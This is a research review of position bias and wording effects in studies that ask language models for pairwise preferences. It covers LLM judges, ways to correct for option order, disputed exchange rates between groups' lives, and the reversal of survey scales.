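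Judging summaries resembles stating a preference, since the model is asked in the main prompt which summary it prefers and answers in the same form. But one summary can be more accurate or complete than another, so a judge whose verdict changes with the order has made a mistake at least once. There is no such standard for choosing between a car and $3,000, and "Equal" may be true there, not just an admission that the judge can't see a difference. The summary prompts are also much longer, and the favoured position depends on where the article is. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models use an "Equal" option inconsistently, but its rates may not apply to preference studies.

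*Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a closer setting, moral dilemmas with two possible actions. Models can also answer "Equal" or "Depends", which separates indifference from a judgement that depends on missing details. The study leaves both answers out of its rankings and reports their frequency separately, so that a lack of preference is not counted as a choice.

### Which cases each reading explains

Tie-breaking explains choices between identical portfolios, and probably many choices between arbitrary labels, where the model has little or no other basis for choosing. Distortion explains Haiku's choices between Pale Linen and Oyster, and choices in the other pairs where position decided every answer at temperature 0 but a preference appeared at temperature 1. Either explanation could fit the seven résumé pairs with no significant winner. Either could also fit GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and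 a car, and someone would need to test more amounts of money to tell which.

Appendix G is therefore right that order effects are compatible with real preferences, but it does not show that a model that always answers "A" is indifferent. Under both readings, the position bias must also be able to change direction with the quality of the options and the layout of the prompt. Neither a single placeholder nor a single premium can produce that pattern.

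## What averaging hides in real data, and other ways to correct for order

Averaging over both orders can hide a strong effect of position, even when the researchers know about the problem. One example is a study of whether language models favour machine-written text. Its public records let a second researcher split some of the averages into the results for each order.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote their own descriptions of the same items. Each model then read pairs of descriptions, one by a person and one by a model, and had to recommend one of the two. Every pair appeared in both orders. On average, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, while human assistants chose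 them 36% of the time. (Only 13 assistants took part.)

These percentages pool the two orders. A model that always takes the first text scores 50% on this measure whatever it prefers, because the machine-written text comes first once and second once. More generally, if position decides a share *d* of the items, and the model picks the machine-written text for a share *c* of the others, then

$$\text{score}=\tfrac12 d+c\,(1-d)$$

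Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their averages may understate the models' preference for machine-written text. In their example, a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, scores only 58%.

### The reanalysis

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used the same records to ask whether models prefer their own writing to other models'. For 27 runs, each with one model judging one author's descriptions, the records show how often the judge chose the first text. This rate ranged from 0.109, for GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries, to 0.923, for Llama judging Mixtral's product descriptions. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. Removing those items changed the machine-written text's share of choices by 14.5 percentage points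 on average, and by 42.4 points in one run.

Such differences can create a false preference. Here are two models' choices between product descriptions:

| Judge | Position decided, own text | Position decided, other models' text | Own text's score minus others', all items | Same, without items decided by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 26% | −19.5 points | +1.9 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26% | 58% | +12.1 points | +0.2 points |

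The averages make Llama look biased against its own writing and Mixtral look biased towards its own. Both differences nearly vanish among the items that each judge decided the same way in both orders. Llama's text scored lower because position decided more of the comparisons involving it, which pulled its score closer to 50%.

Żatuchin writes that position lowered the score for Llama's own text from 0.83 to 0.63. The 0.83 seems to be a slip, because it equals the average score of the *other* models' texts (0.63 plus the difference of 0.195). Position decided 72% of the items, so the formula above gives a share of about 0.96 for the rest. The same calculation gives about 0.94 for the other models' texts, which fits the small difference in the last column.

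Across all 75 combinations of judge, author and dataset, models chose their own text 1.9 points more often than expected from each author's general appeal and each judge's general leaning. To test this difference, Żatuchin matched each author with a judge as its "own" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 gave a difference at least as large. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a true own-text preference of 5 points, so a preference that large is unlikely in these models, but one of 2 or 3 points remains possible.

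Żatuchin also concludes that position bias doesn't depend on whose text the model is judging, because position decided 42% of items that included the judge's own text and 41% of those that didn't. But these figures average four rows of data, including the two in the table, which show large differences in opposite directions. The conclusion is therefore better supported for the pooled data than for any single model. Position bias was also unstable over time. Two runs of GPT-3.5 on the same day, judging the same film summaries, had first-choice rates of 0.11 and 0.49.

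### One set of counts, three answers

Żatuchin's way of removing position, which is to drop the items it decided, is one of several corrections in use, and they can disagree. Suppose a model compares 100 machine-written descriptions with human-written ones, in both orders, with these results:

| Choice across the two orders | Items |
|---|---|
| Machine-written text both times | 40 |
| Human-written text both times | 10 |
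| First text both times | 50 |
| Second text both times | 0 |

The model chose the machine-written text for 90 items when it came first and for 40 when it came second. How strongly does the model prefer machine-written text?

- **Averaging both orders** gives (90 + 40)/200 = 65%.
- **Keeping only the items that agree** gives 40/50 = 80%.
- **Averaging the log-odds** gives 71%. The log-odds of choosing the machine-written text are 2.20 when it comes first and −0.41 when it comes second. Their average is 0.90, which corresponds to 71%.

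Each answer is right under a different assumption about how the model chooses. If position alone decides half the items and has no effect on the rest, the model chooses the machine-written text 80% of the time on the rest, but its preferences on the first half remain unknown. If every item instead has a utility gap of 0.9 and a position premium of 1.3, the model would choose the machine-written text 71% of the time without the premium. It should choose that text 65% of the time when the two texts appear in random order.

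If every item had the same gap and premium, and the random draws were independent, we would expect about 36, 6, 54 and 4 items in the four rows. The last row would then be empty only about 2% of the time, so the observed zero is evidence against this simple version of the additive model. The pooled figures of 90 and 40 don't show this, so a study needs to keep the two answers for each item paired.

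### What each correction assumes

| Correction | Procedure | Assumption | Queries per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the frequencies | Ask in both orders and take the mean share | Position adds the same number of percentage points in both orders | 2 |
| Keep agreements | Ask in both orders and drop pairs with different winners | Position decides some pairs outright and does not affect the others | 2, and some pairs are lost |
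| Settle at random | Ask in both orders and flip a coin if the winners differ | A disagreement means that neither option is better | 2 |
| Fit a position parameter | Estimate the premium and all the values together | Position adds the same log-odds to every pair | 1 or 2 |
| Subtract a label prior | Estimate each label's average score and remove the difference | Every label would score equally on average if there were no bias | 1, with access to token scores |
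| Average the log-odds | Take the mean log-odds for an option over both orders | Position adds the same log-odds in both orders of a pair | 2, with access to token scores |

Averaging frequencies is simple, and *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs, proves that it is exact if the bias is additive in probability. In the example, position would then add or subtract 25 points around a true 65%. This can't hold for strong preferences, since an option that wins 90% of the time has no room to gain 25 points. The *AnyJev Technical Report* argues that averaging log-odds, which have no such ceiling, is likewise exact if the bias is additive in log-odds.

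Averaging loses little sensitivity for many real models and a lot for a few. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly 15 LLM judges' answers responded to differences in quality, first by averaging and then with a fit that includes a position term. Averaging gave 93% of the fitted sensitivity for the median judge, 71% for Google's gemma-3n-E4B and 54% for Meta's Llama-4-Scout.

Work on LLM judges often keeps only the verdicts that are the same in both orders. *Rehearse* (2026), a system that predicts which changes to a machine-learning experiment will work, does this, which cut the spread between its repeated runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points. The more often a model's verdict changes with order, the more data this rule discards. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite,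 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, so the rule would leave less than a quarter of the data for Llama.

When the two orders disagree, choosing the preferred option by coin flip avoids discarding the pair. Guan and Du (2026) do this in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, where a model's candidate solutions to a problem compete in knockout tournaments and every comparison needs a winner. Their judges chose the first solution in 32–68% of comparisons, depending on the task and on which model wrote the solutions. In the worked example, coin flips give 65% on average, the same as averaging, but the 50 flips add a standard error of 3.5 points. In a preference study, this noise has no benefit and can create cycles in the preferences.

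### Fitting the premium

According to *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025), Davidson and Beaver added an order term to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977, and the same kind of term can represent the advantage of playing white in chess. The usual version assumes that this advantage is the same for every player, although stronger players may make better use of the white pieces. The results of the experiments with colours and résumés also violate this assumption, because the order effect varied with the quality of the options.

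Liusie and colleagues applied the idea to comparisons by language models in 2024, to avoid running each comparison in both orders. They reasoned that if a researcher draws pairs at random, the first text is on average no better than the second, so any overall preference for the first must be bias. Llama 2 7B gave the first text an average probability of 0.78, and Mistral 7B gave it 0.51. Correcting for the bias greatly improved the rankings from Llama's one-order comparisons and made little difference to Mistral's. With the same number of queries, Mistral's corrected one-order comparisons ranked a set of stories about as well as comparisons in both orders, and often better when there were few queries.

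The shortcut can underestimate the premium, because it converts an average probability into log-odds. Suppose the premium is 3 and the utility gap is +3 in half the pairs and −3 in the other half. The average probability of choosing the first option is then 75%, which the shortcut converts to a premium of only 1.1. Estimating the premium and the utilities together avoids this problem.

Liu and colleagues added a position term to a statistical model of 65,208 judgments from four datasets, which reduced the error in predicting new judgments (measured by log loss) by 14–23%. Much of this reduction is unsurprising, since the judgments depended on order and the simpler model had no term for it. The comparison with human votes is more informative. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, adding the term changed the top-ranked chatbot from claude-v1 to GPT-4 and made the ranking of all six chatbots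 match the human ranking. It improved predictions of individual human votes only slightly, with log loss falling from 0.569 to 0.560.

Statistical fitting cannot recover a preference that does not affect the answers. One judge in the data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first response in more than 99% of judgments, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even with an order term in the model. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) still recommends a Bradley–Terry model with an order term, instead of average win rates, as the minimum for comparing models.

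### Subtracting a prior, or changing the prompt

*RBCorr* (2026) corrects a bias towards particular answers, such as "Yes" or "A", by comparing their average log probabilities over a set of questions. If the correct answers are evenly balanced, these averages should be equal, so the method subtracts any difference. A preference study has no correct answers, but it can create a similar balance by randomly assigning each option to "A" or "B". Without random assignment, the correction can remove a real preference, for example if "A" is always the better outcome.

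Another approach is to change the prompt so that neither option comes entirely first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Split and Merge*, cut two long answers into segments and interleave them. When they asked the judges directly which answer was better, Claude 2's agreement across orders rose from 28% to 83%, and GPT-4's rose from 93% to 97%. Part of this gain may come from repeated attempts, because the procedure tries a second way of splitting the answers if the first gives inconsistent verdicts. A judge that answered at random would agree with itself 50% of the time with one attempt and 75% of the time with two. However, GPT-3.5's verdicts also agreed better with human evaluators' verdicts, which repeated attempts alone would not explain. Preference studies can rarely use the method, because their options are usually too short to split, such as "a car" and "$3,000".

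### Discarding pairs keeps the easy comparisons

The pairs that an agreement rule keeps are not a random sample. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models judge which of two school texts was easier to understand, using 200 texts that teachers had already compared. The table shows how often three of the models chose the same text in both orders, for the quarter of pairs whose teacher ratings were closest and the quarter whose ratings were furthest apart.

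| Model | All pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% |

With Gemma 3 4B, an agreement rule would keep a far pair about five times as often as a close one. Accuracy on the remaining pairs can be high. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judgements about search results, a Qwen model was 93% accurate on one dataset once the researchers left out pairs whose winner changed with the order. That figure measures accuracy only on the pairs the model judged consistently, not how many of those pairs there were.

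The rule can also inflate coherence. Pokharel and colleagues found in simulations that most cycles involve options close together on the scale. Those are the pairs the rule tends to discard. Brocai and Becker treated order-dependent verdicts as ties and found that 0.0% of triads were cyclic for every model, including Gemma 3 4B, which changed its verdict on 78% of pairs. A near-zero cycle rate after this treatment is therefore poor evidence of a stable ranking. Gemma's inconsistency showed up instead in the 27% of its triads where two pairs were ties but the third had a winner, which is the pattern a threshold produces.

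Filtering also exaggerates the strength of preferences when answers are random draws. Suppose a model has a utility gap of 1 and no position premium, so it chooses *x* 73% of the time. It chooses *x* in both orders 53% of the time and *y* in both orders 7% of the time, so *x* accounts for 88% of the agreements. In the additive model, the log-odds among agreements are always exactly twice the utility gap, because the position premium cancels out. Filtering doesn't produce a preference in a model that answers by coin flip, since its agreements still split evenly, but it makes weak preferences look strong.

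Brocai and Becker instead conclude from the same pattern that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. Gemma 3 4B's ranking of the texts correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's at 0.69, even though GPT-5.4-nano changed its verdict far less often. This is reassuring for studies that need only a rough order, but less so for estimates of exchange rates, which depend on finding the point where two options are nearly equal.

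### What to report beside the average

Readers can check for most of these problems if a study reports the choice frequencies for each order separately. In the worked example, a reader who knows that the option was chosen 90% of the time when first and 40% when second can calculate both the average and the log-odds correction. The correction can't be calculated from the 65% average alone.

A study should also report the flip rate, with a baseline from repeating identical prompts. *JEV versus LLMs* repeated 493 identical requests and got the same winner 98.6% of the time, so randomness explains only a small part of its flip rates of nearly 9%. The study also fitted its scale separately to each order, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.982, so order changed individual choices more than it changed the final scale. Studies should also define "flip rate", because *The Coin Flip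 Judge?* (2026) uses it for the share of answers across identical runs that differ from the most common one.

Finally, a study should report how many pairs came out near 50–50, for example between 40% and 60%, and how many of these came from random choice, from position when the model had no measurable preference, or from position overriding a preference. If a closed model returns only letters and position decides nearly every answer, the study should report the last two groups together as unresolved. If a model may answer "Equal", the study should count those answers separately. The model's confidence cannot replace this breakdown. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, the models gave contradictory verdicts with over 95% confidence in both orders for about three-quarters of the tied pairs, so most of these ties did not come from random choice.

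All of this requires recording the order of the options with each answer. Żatuchin could study position in only 27 runs because the repository didn't store that information for the others. He recommends that future studies record it for every trial, so that researchers can model the effect of position instead of dropping the affected items.

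## Rewording the question in pairwise preference studies

Two options can appear in only two orders, so a researcher can ask in both and correct for position. It is harder to correct for wording, because no set of wordings covers every way to ask a question. A changed answer is also harder to interpret, because the new wording may have changed what is being asked. Much of the dispute about wording in preference studies is over whether a reworded question is a paraphrase or a different question.

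### Refitting the utilities with new prompts

Mazeika and colleagues tested their scale by changing the prompt, fitting the utilities again and correlating the results. One of their checks used translated prompts. These are the others:

| What changed | Examples |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Capital letters, punctuation, spacing, typing errors |
| Question | "Which option do you prefer?" or "Which of these choices would you select?" |
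| Labels | A/B, Red/Blue, Alpha/Beta, 1/2, One/Two, X/Y, C/D |
| Context | A long software task comes before the question |

In the context check, the prompt contains a bug report, the relevant code and a patch, followed by the preference question. One such question is whether the model would rather see OpenAI's model weights saved from deletion or a child saved from a terminal illness.

The correlations were high for every kind of change, in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The team also tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes while revealing the software material in ten stages. In GPT-4o-mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If these are slopes per stage, the steepest adds up to about 0.6 by the end, on a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3. A drift of that size could reorder outcomes that start close together, but not those that start far apart.

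These checks cover two OpenAI models, whereas the study's claims about coherence cover 23. Mazeika and colleagues also use a weak baseline, comparing their correlations with those of randomly generated utilities, which would be near zero. Any model that roughly separates good outcomes from bad ones would score far higher on a list that includes both disasters and gifts. And if the refits pooled both option orders, as the main experiments did, new labels could have changed the position premium without changing the correlation much.

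### A high correlation can hide a large change

The checks use Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, regardless of scale. If a new wording halved every utility, the correlation with the original utilities would be exactly 1. But an option whose utility was 2 higher than another's, and which won 88% of the time, would now be only 1 higher and win 73% of the time.

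Halving every utility leaves exchange rates alone, but other changes do not. To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fit a logarithmic curve to the utilities of each good:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

Here *N* is the quantity, such as the number of people saved. If two goods share the same *a*, then one unit of the first is worth

$$e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$$

units of the second. The exponential turns a modest distance between two curves into a large ratio.

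Take *a* = 1 and suppose that a new wording lowers the curve for Japanese lives but leaves the one for American lives where it was:

| People saved | American, both wordings | Japanese, first wording | Japanese, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.82 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 4.12 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 6.43 | 5.14 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 8.73 | 7.44 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 11.03 | 9.74 |

The ten utilities under the first wording correlate at 0.98 with the ten under the second, but the exchange rate falls from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The correlation stays high because most of the variation in utility comes from the number of people, which affects the utilities similarly under both wordings. Adding outcomes such as asteroid strikes would bring the correlation even closer to 1.

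### Stating what happens to the other group

The two exchange rates in this example come from a real test. After the paper appeared, an independent replicator reran its published code on GPT-4o, using the questions about saving people from terminal illness. The original options leave out what happens to the group that the model doesn't choose. The replicator added it. In shortened form, the two templates are:

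| Template | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 Christians saved | 500 Muslims saved |
| Reworded | 600 Christians saved, 500 Muslims die | 500 Muslims saved, 600 Christians die |

The exchange rates moved much closer to one:

| Exchange rate in GPT-4o | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
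| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The groups stayed in the same order under both templates, with Nigerian lives ranked above Japanese and American ones, and Muslim lives above atheist and Christian ones. But the gaps shrank by 44% to 82% on a logarithmic scale. Given the noise in the method, the replicator was not sure that a rate of 1.4 could be distinguished from 1. With the original template, the replicator also got rates of about 6 in both cases where Mazeika and colleagues reported roughly 10, so these rates are uncertain even when the wording stays fixed.

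If GPT-4o had already treated the original question as a choice between two groups, the extra sentence should have made little difference. If a chooser minds each group's deaths in proportion to how much it values their rescue, mentioning the deaths gives both groups more weight in the same proportion, so the point of indifference doesn't move. Either GPT-4o did not treat the original question that way, or the new sentence did something besides clarify it. For instance, both groups now appear in both options, so any general association GPT-4o has with the word "Christian" or "Japanese" may partly cancel out. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

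The replicator favoured the first because of an answer from GPT-4o-mini. When the options were saving one Muslim from a terminal illness or receiving $30, the model chose the money with a probability of 68%. It explained that the money would benefit it directly, while the question gave too little context about how the saved life would affect the world or its own circumstances. The replicator inferred that the model was comparing two pieces of news. Someone is always recovering from an illness, so hearing about one more case changes little, whereas an unexpected $30 is good news.

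The model's choice of $30 over saving a life is weaker evidence than it looks, because the money was listed second. When the replicator swapped the options, the model had a 99.999% probability of choosing to save the life. The half-difference gives a utility gap of about 5.4 in favour of the life and an advantage of about 6.1 for whichever option comes second. Without that advantage, the model would choose the life more than 99% of the time.

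### A paraphrase or a different question?

Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the team meant each option to be read as news. The model was supposed to compare the states of the world implied by each piece of news, relative to an assumed baseline. Saying that one group lives and the other dies describes different states of the world, so he would not expect the same utilities.

Mazeika also could not reproduce the $30 answer, and found that GPT-4o-mini chose the life more than 95% of the time. When the replicator tried again with the same prompt, the model sometimes favoured the money by about 60% to 40% and at other times favoured the life by about 90% to 10%. It tended to stay with one pattern for several requests in a row. Both sides agreed that sums of money were near the bottom of the fitted scale, so this dispute doesn't affect the exchange rates between groups.

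Later in the exchange, Mazeika argued that the options were mutually exclusive because the prompts described people "who would otherwise die", and said that adding this phrase had barely changed the size of the utilities. The replicator answered that the published chart seemed to come from a version without the phrase, and asked why spelling out the choice had shrunk the gaps so much if the original had already made it clear.

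The reworded template is a different question from the original, going by Mazeika's own account of what the original meant. Someone who hears that a person has recovered also learns that the person was ill. The replicator gave the example of an American cured of malaria. Malaria is rare in the United States, so the news might be a sign of an outbreak, and someone who values all lives equally could prefer to hear about a cure in Nigeria. Mazeika replied that terminal illness exists everywhere. That is a fair answer to the example, but it doesn't show that preferring one piece of news to another means being willing to sacrifice one group for the other.

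The paper nevertheless describes its results as trades, with GPT-4o giving up about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. A trade involves a loss, and only the reworded template states one. The rewording therefore changes the meaning of the original prompt, but it fits the published interpretation better. The original rates can still describe which news GPT-4o prefers, but they are poor evidence of how many lives it would sacrifice.

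The wording of an option can matter as much as the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A smaller replication tested GPT-4o-mini, using years of healthy life as the good. The model valued these years much more when they went to "you" than when a note added that "you" meant an AI assistant. It valued them much less again when the option named an AI assistant without using the word "you". If GPT-4o-mini had taken "you" to mean itself, the note should have changed nothing. A high value for "your" wellbeing may therefore not reflect self-interest.

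### Fifty versions of one question

One rewording can show that an answer is sensitive to wording, but measuring how widely answers vary takes more than one. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used 50 rewordings of "Which of these two names do you prefer?" They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write them in batches of ten.

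The options were 200 numbers below 1,000, 200 common American first names and 199 invented city names. For each set, the team drew 200 pairs and showed them in both orders with all 50 prompts, which makes 20,000 comparisons per model. The models replied with the chosen name or number, so letter labels played no part. ("Bouba" and "kiki" are a soft and a sharp nonsense word. Most of the models leaned towards names with softer letters.)

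Some preferences were clear when the researchers pooled all the prompts. The five models picked the higher of two numbers 70–79% of the time, and 65–75% of the time they picked the name that was more common among babies born in 2020. When the researchers calculated the same figures separately for each prompt, all 21 of the preferences they plotted for Gemini 2.5 Flash varied more between prompts than sampling noise could explain. Several even changed direction, with the model favouring a feature under some prompts and its absence under others.

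Other preferences held across nearly every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently favoured cities named after ancient or mythical places and avoided those named after medieval trades or chess terms. A study that uses a single prompt may not distinguish a preference that depends on one wording from one that holds across 50 wordings.

How much the prompt matters also depends on the options. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between numbers, the prompt accounted for 19.5% of the variance in win rates and the pair of numbers for 9.9%. For names, the prompt accounted for 6.7% and the pair for 42.2%. In Gemini 3 Flash, the differences between prompts were no larger than noise for either numbers or names.

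### Wording also changes the pull of the first option

Blumer and colleagues had a language model sort the 50 prompts by type. At least for names and cities, prompts phrased as commands led to more choices of the first option, and prompts with a phrase inserted in the middle led to more choices of the second. Only three of the prompts are commands, and one of them, "Please identify your preferred option among these two names", is an outlier that the researchers could not explain, so this is weak evidence for a general rule about commands.

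There is better evidence that individual prompts differ. A prompt that makes Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to choose the first of two names tends to do the same for cities. The type of option also matters. Over the same 50 prompts, Haiku chose the first-listed name 82% of the time but the first-listed city only 51% of the time. This is another reason to measure the position premium with the wording and options under study.

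### The most consistent prompt was about sorting

Some of the 50 prompts change the meaning of the question, although Gemini was instructed to keep it the same. One asks, "Regarding these two names, which one would you put first?" Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose the name that comes first in the alphabet, which is sensible if the question is about sorting. Other prompts ask which number has "greater intrinsic value" or would "score higher" in the model's estimation, and these may suggest the larger number. Part of the spread between prompts therefore comes from these differences in meaning.

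Blumer and colleagues also measured how consistent the choices were under each prompt by estimating the smallest share they would have to discard for the rest to fit one ranking. A model that always picked the first option would score 50%, because each pair appears in both orders and they would have to discard one of the two contradictory answers.

For numbers, the prompt about putting one first scored 0.2%, so the choices formed an almost perfect ranking. "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" scored about 33%, though it is much closer to a question about preference. Anyone who chose the prompt with the most coherent answers would have used the first one and measured the model's knowledge of numerical order. For names, the scores ranged from 10% to 28%, excluding one prompt that produced alphabetical order. When the researchers took the majority answer over all 50 prompts, the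 score was 7% for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers.

### Liking a film and recommending it

The film study offers a cleaner contrast because Jee and Shaw decided in advance which wordings should give matching results. They asked four large models which of two films they preferred, which they liked more and which was closer to their taste. In a fourth version, they asked the models to recommend one of the films to a general audience. Each model made 4,000 comparisons per wording, and the researchers ranked the 200 films separately for each set of comparisons.

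| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Between "prefer", "like" and "taste" | 0.843–0.884, depending on the model |
| Between those three and the recommendation | about 0.26–0.31 |
| Between repeated runs of "prefer" | 0.831–0.925 (all eight models in the study) |

Repeated runs with the same wording do not produce identical rankings, because each run draws different pairs and orders. The correlations between the three similar wordings (first row) fall within the range for repeated runs (last row). Most of the difference between the three wordings' rankings could therefore be measurement noise.

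People don't always recommend the films they like best either. Someone can love a slow Japanese classic and still suggest a popular comedy for a party. The low correlation therefore isn't evidence that the models' preferences are unstable, but it does mean the film ranking is a poor guide to which films these models would suggest to the public.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of which countries models prefer, found a similar contrast. It changed either the wording of the request or the setting, such as a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. In Llama 3.3 70B, with 63,000 answers for each wording, paraphrasing shifted the preferences far less than changing the setting did. This is consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that utilities stayed stable after long software tasks. A request for a Reddit post changes what kind of answer is appropriate, but an earlier bug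 report gives the model no reason to change its answer to a question about kayaks.

Researchers can also check whether a rewrite has kept the question's meaning before using it. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite 285 questions, such as one about rain falling on an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat, and kept 262 of the rewrites. The study found the models' choices robust to these rewrites, but does not claim that they would hold under every rewording.

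### Direction, rank and magnitude

How much wording matters depends on what researchers want to conclude. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of online shopping, shows this because it reports the same quantities under four equivalent instructions. It measures how strongly sales messages influence GPT-4o and expresses the effect as a percentage of the price. One type of sales message is "social proof", which describes a product's popularity with other buyers.

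| Message | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak social proof | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Moderate social proof | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Neutral sentence | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Strong social proof | 12.0% | 17.7% | 10.2% | 16.7% |
| Gain or loss framing | 17.2% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Very strong social proof | 20.0% | 22.1% | 16.4% | 24.7% |

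When a preference is strong, the most reliable conclusion is its direction, meaning which option is preferred. Strong social proof beats weak social proof by a factor of at least 15 under every wording. The questions about saving lives kept the same order of groups even when rewording changed their meaning. Direction is less reliable for slight preferences, such as those between two numbers or names, which some prompts reversed.

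Paraphrasing the question mostly preserves the ranking of options, but neighbouring options can swap places. Strong social proof and gain or loss framing swap under the second wording, while the four levels of social proof stay in order throughout. Many such swaps are possible even when the rank correlation is above 0.8, so a correlation that high is better evidence of which options are at the top and bottom of a list than of whether an option is fifth or eighth. Changing the question from liking to recommending can change most of the ranking.

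The magnitude of an effect is the least reliable finding. The effect of strong social proof ranges from 10.2% to 17.7%, but some of that spread must be noise, because there were only 12 answers per pair at each price. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found similar problems when it estimated what models would pay for features such as a harbour view or a higher floor. Paraphrasing changed several of the estimates. In one run, GPT-4o's estimated payment for a higher floor was close to zero. Llama's estimates were the least robust overall.

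Exchange rates are especially sensitive to wording because they magnify small distances between curves. A study that reports an exchange rate should give its range over several paraphrases. It should treat a version that states what is lost as a separate question and report that result separately.

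## Questionnaires and moral dilemmas under changed wording and format

Many studies measure a model's values with questionnaires or moral dilemmas written for people. The model answers "yes" or "no", or picks a point on a scale such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". These answers have fixed meanings, which creates artifacts that swapping two options does not remove.

Researchers had found most of these problems by 2024. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put questions from a US census survey to 43 models, which favoured answer "A" even when the options were in random order. According to *GYROval*, the answers became close to uniformly random once adjusted for order and labels. Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether models share people's response biases. Oh and Demberg (2025) recount in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the models reacted to changes that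 people ignore, such as typos. Röttger and colleagues gave models the Political Compass, a test of political views, and found that they answered differently when forced to choose an option than when allowed to answer freely. Scherrer and colleagues asked models about 1,367 moral scenarios, each in several forms. Later benchmarks reuse the roughly half of these scenarios that had no answer people agreed on.

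### Reversing an ordered scale

On a survey scale, a number is both a label and an amount. If 1 means "very important" and 4 means "not at all important", a model that answers "2" seems to care about the issue. If the scale runs the other way, the same "2" means that it does not. For a model that gives the number *i* whatever the question, on a scale with *k* steps, averaging the two directions gives

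$$\tfrac12\big[i+(k+1-i)\big]=\frac{k+1}{2}$$

This is the midpoint of the scale for every *i*. A model that always answers "1" therefore looks extreme on either version of the scale alone, but neutral when the two are averaged. Reversing a five-point scale can't reveal a habit of answering "3", because 3 is the midpoint in both directions. Reversal may also make a question harder, since people usually expect a higher number to mean more of something.

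Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured these shifts in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other large models. Using 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, they varied the direction of the scale and whether the model replied with a number or the full text of an answer. Each change shifted the answers of all five models, often by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. When each format has the same number of answers, their measure is half the distance between the two averages, so a shift of 0.114 puts the averages 0.23 apart, about two-thirds of a step on a four-point scale. In a study that matches models to national averages, reversing the scale could be enough to change which country a model matches.

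In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on survey answers typical of two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, in varying proportions, then tested them with several question templates. Rewording the instruction made little difference to how closely a model agreed with each group. Replacing the option numbers with letters weakened the trained preference, in some cases greatly. Reversing the options usually made a model trained mostly on one group's answers agree more with the other group. The format apparently mattered because the models had learned to give certain numbers as well as certain opinions.

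Training on numbered answers may have caused this, so the team also tested three ordinary instruction-tuned models. For each template, the table shows how often a model's answer differed from its answer under another template, averaged over the other four.

| Template | Answers that differed, range over three models |
|---|---|
| Standard, with numbered options | 36.2–38.8% |
| "Which statement is closer to your own view?" | 28.7–38.0% |
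| "There is no right answer here." | 28.0–40.5% |
| Letters instead of numbers | 34.0–44.8% |
| Options in reverse order | 47.2–51.0% |

Every row includes comparisons with the reversed template, which inflates the figures in the first four rows. Without those comparisons, two templates produce different answers to 26–35% of questions on average. Reversal changes the most answers, but rewording and relabelling still change roughly three in ten. The questions were also unusually contested, because the team kept only those on which the two groups disagreed.

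### Agreeing with a statement and with its opposite

Questionnaire designers have long guarded against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. For example, a test of neuroticism may include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", which someone with a consistent personality should answer in opposite ways.

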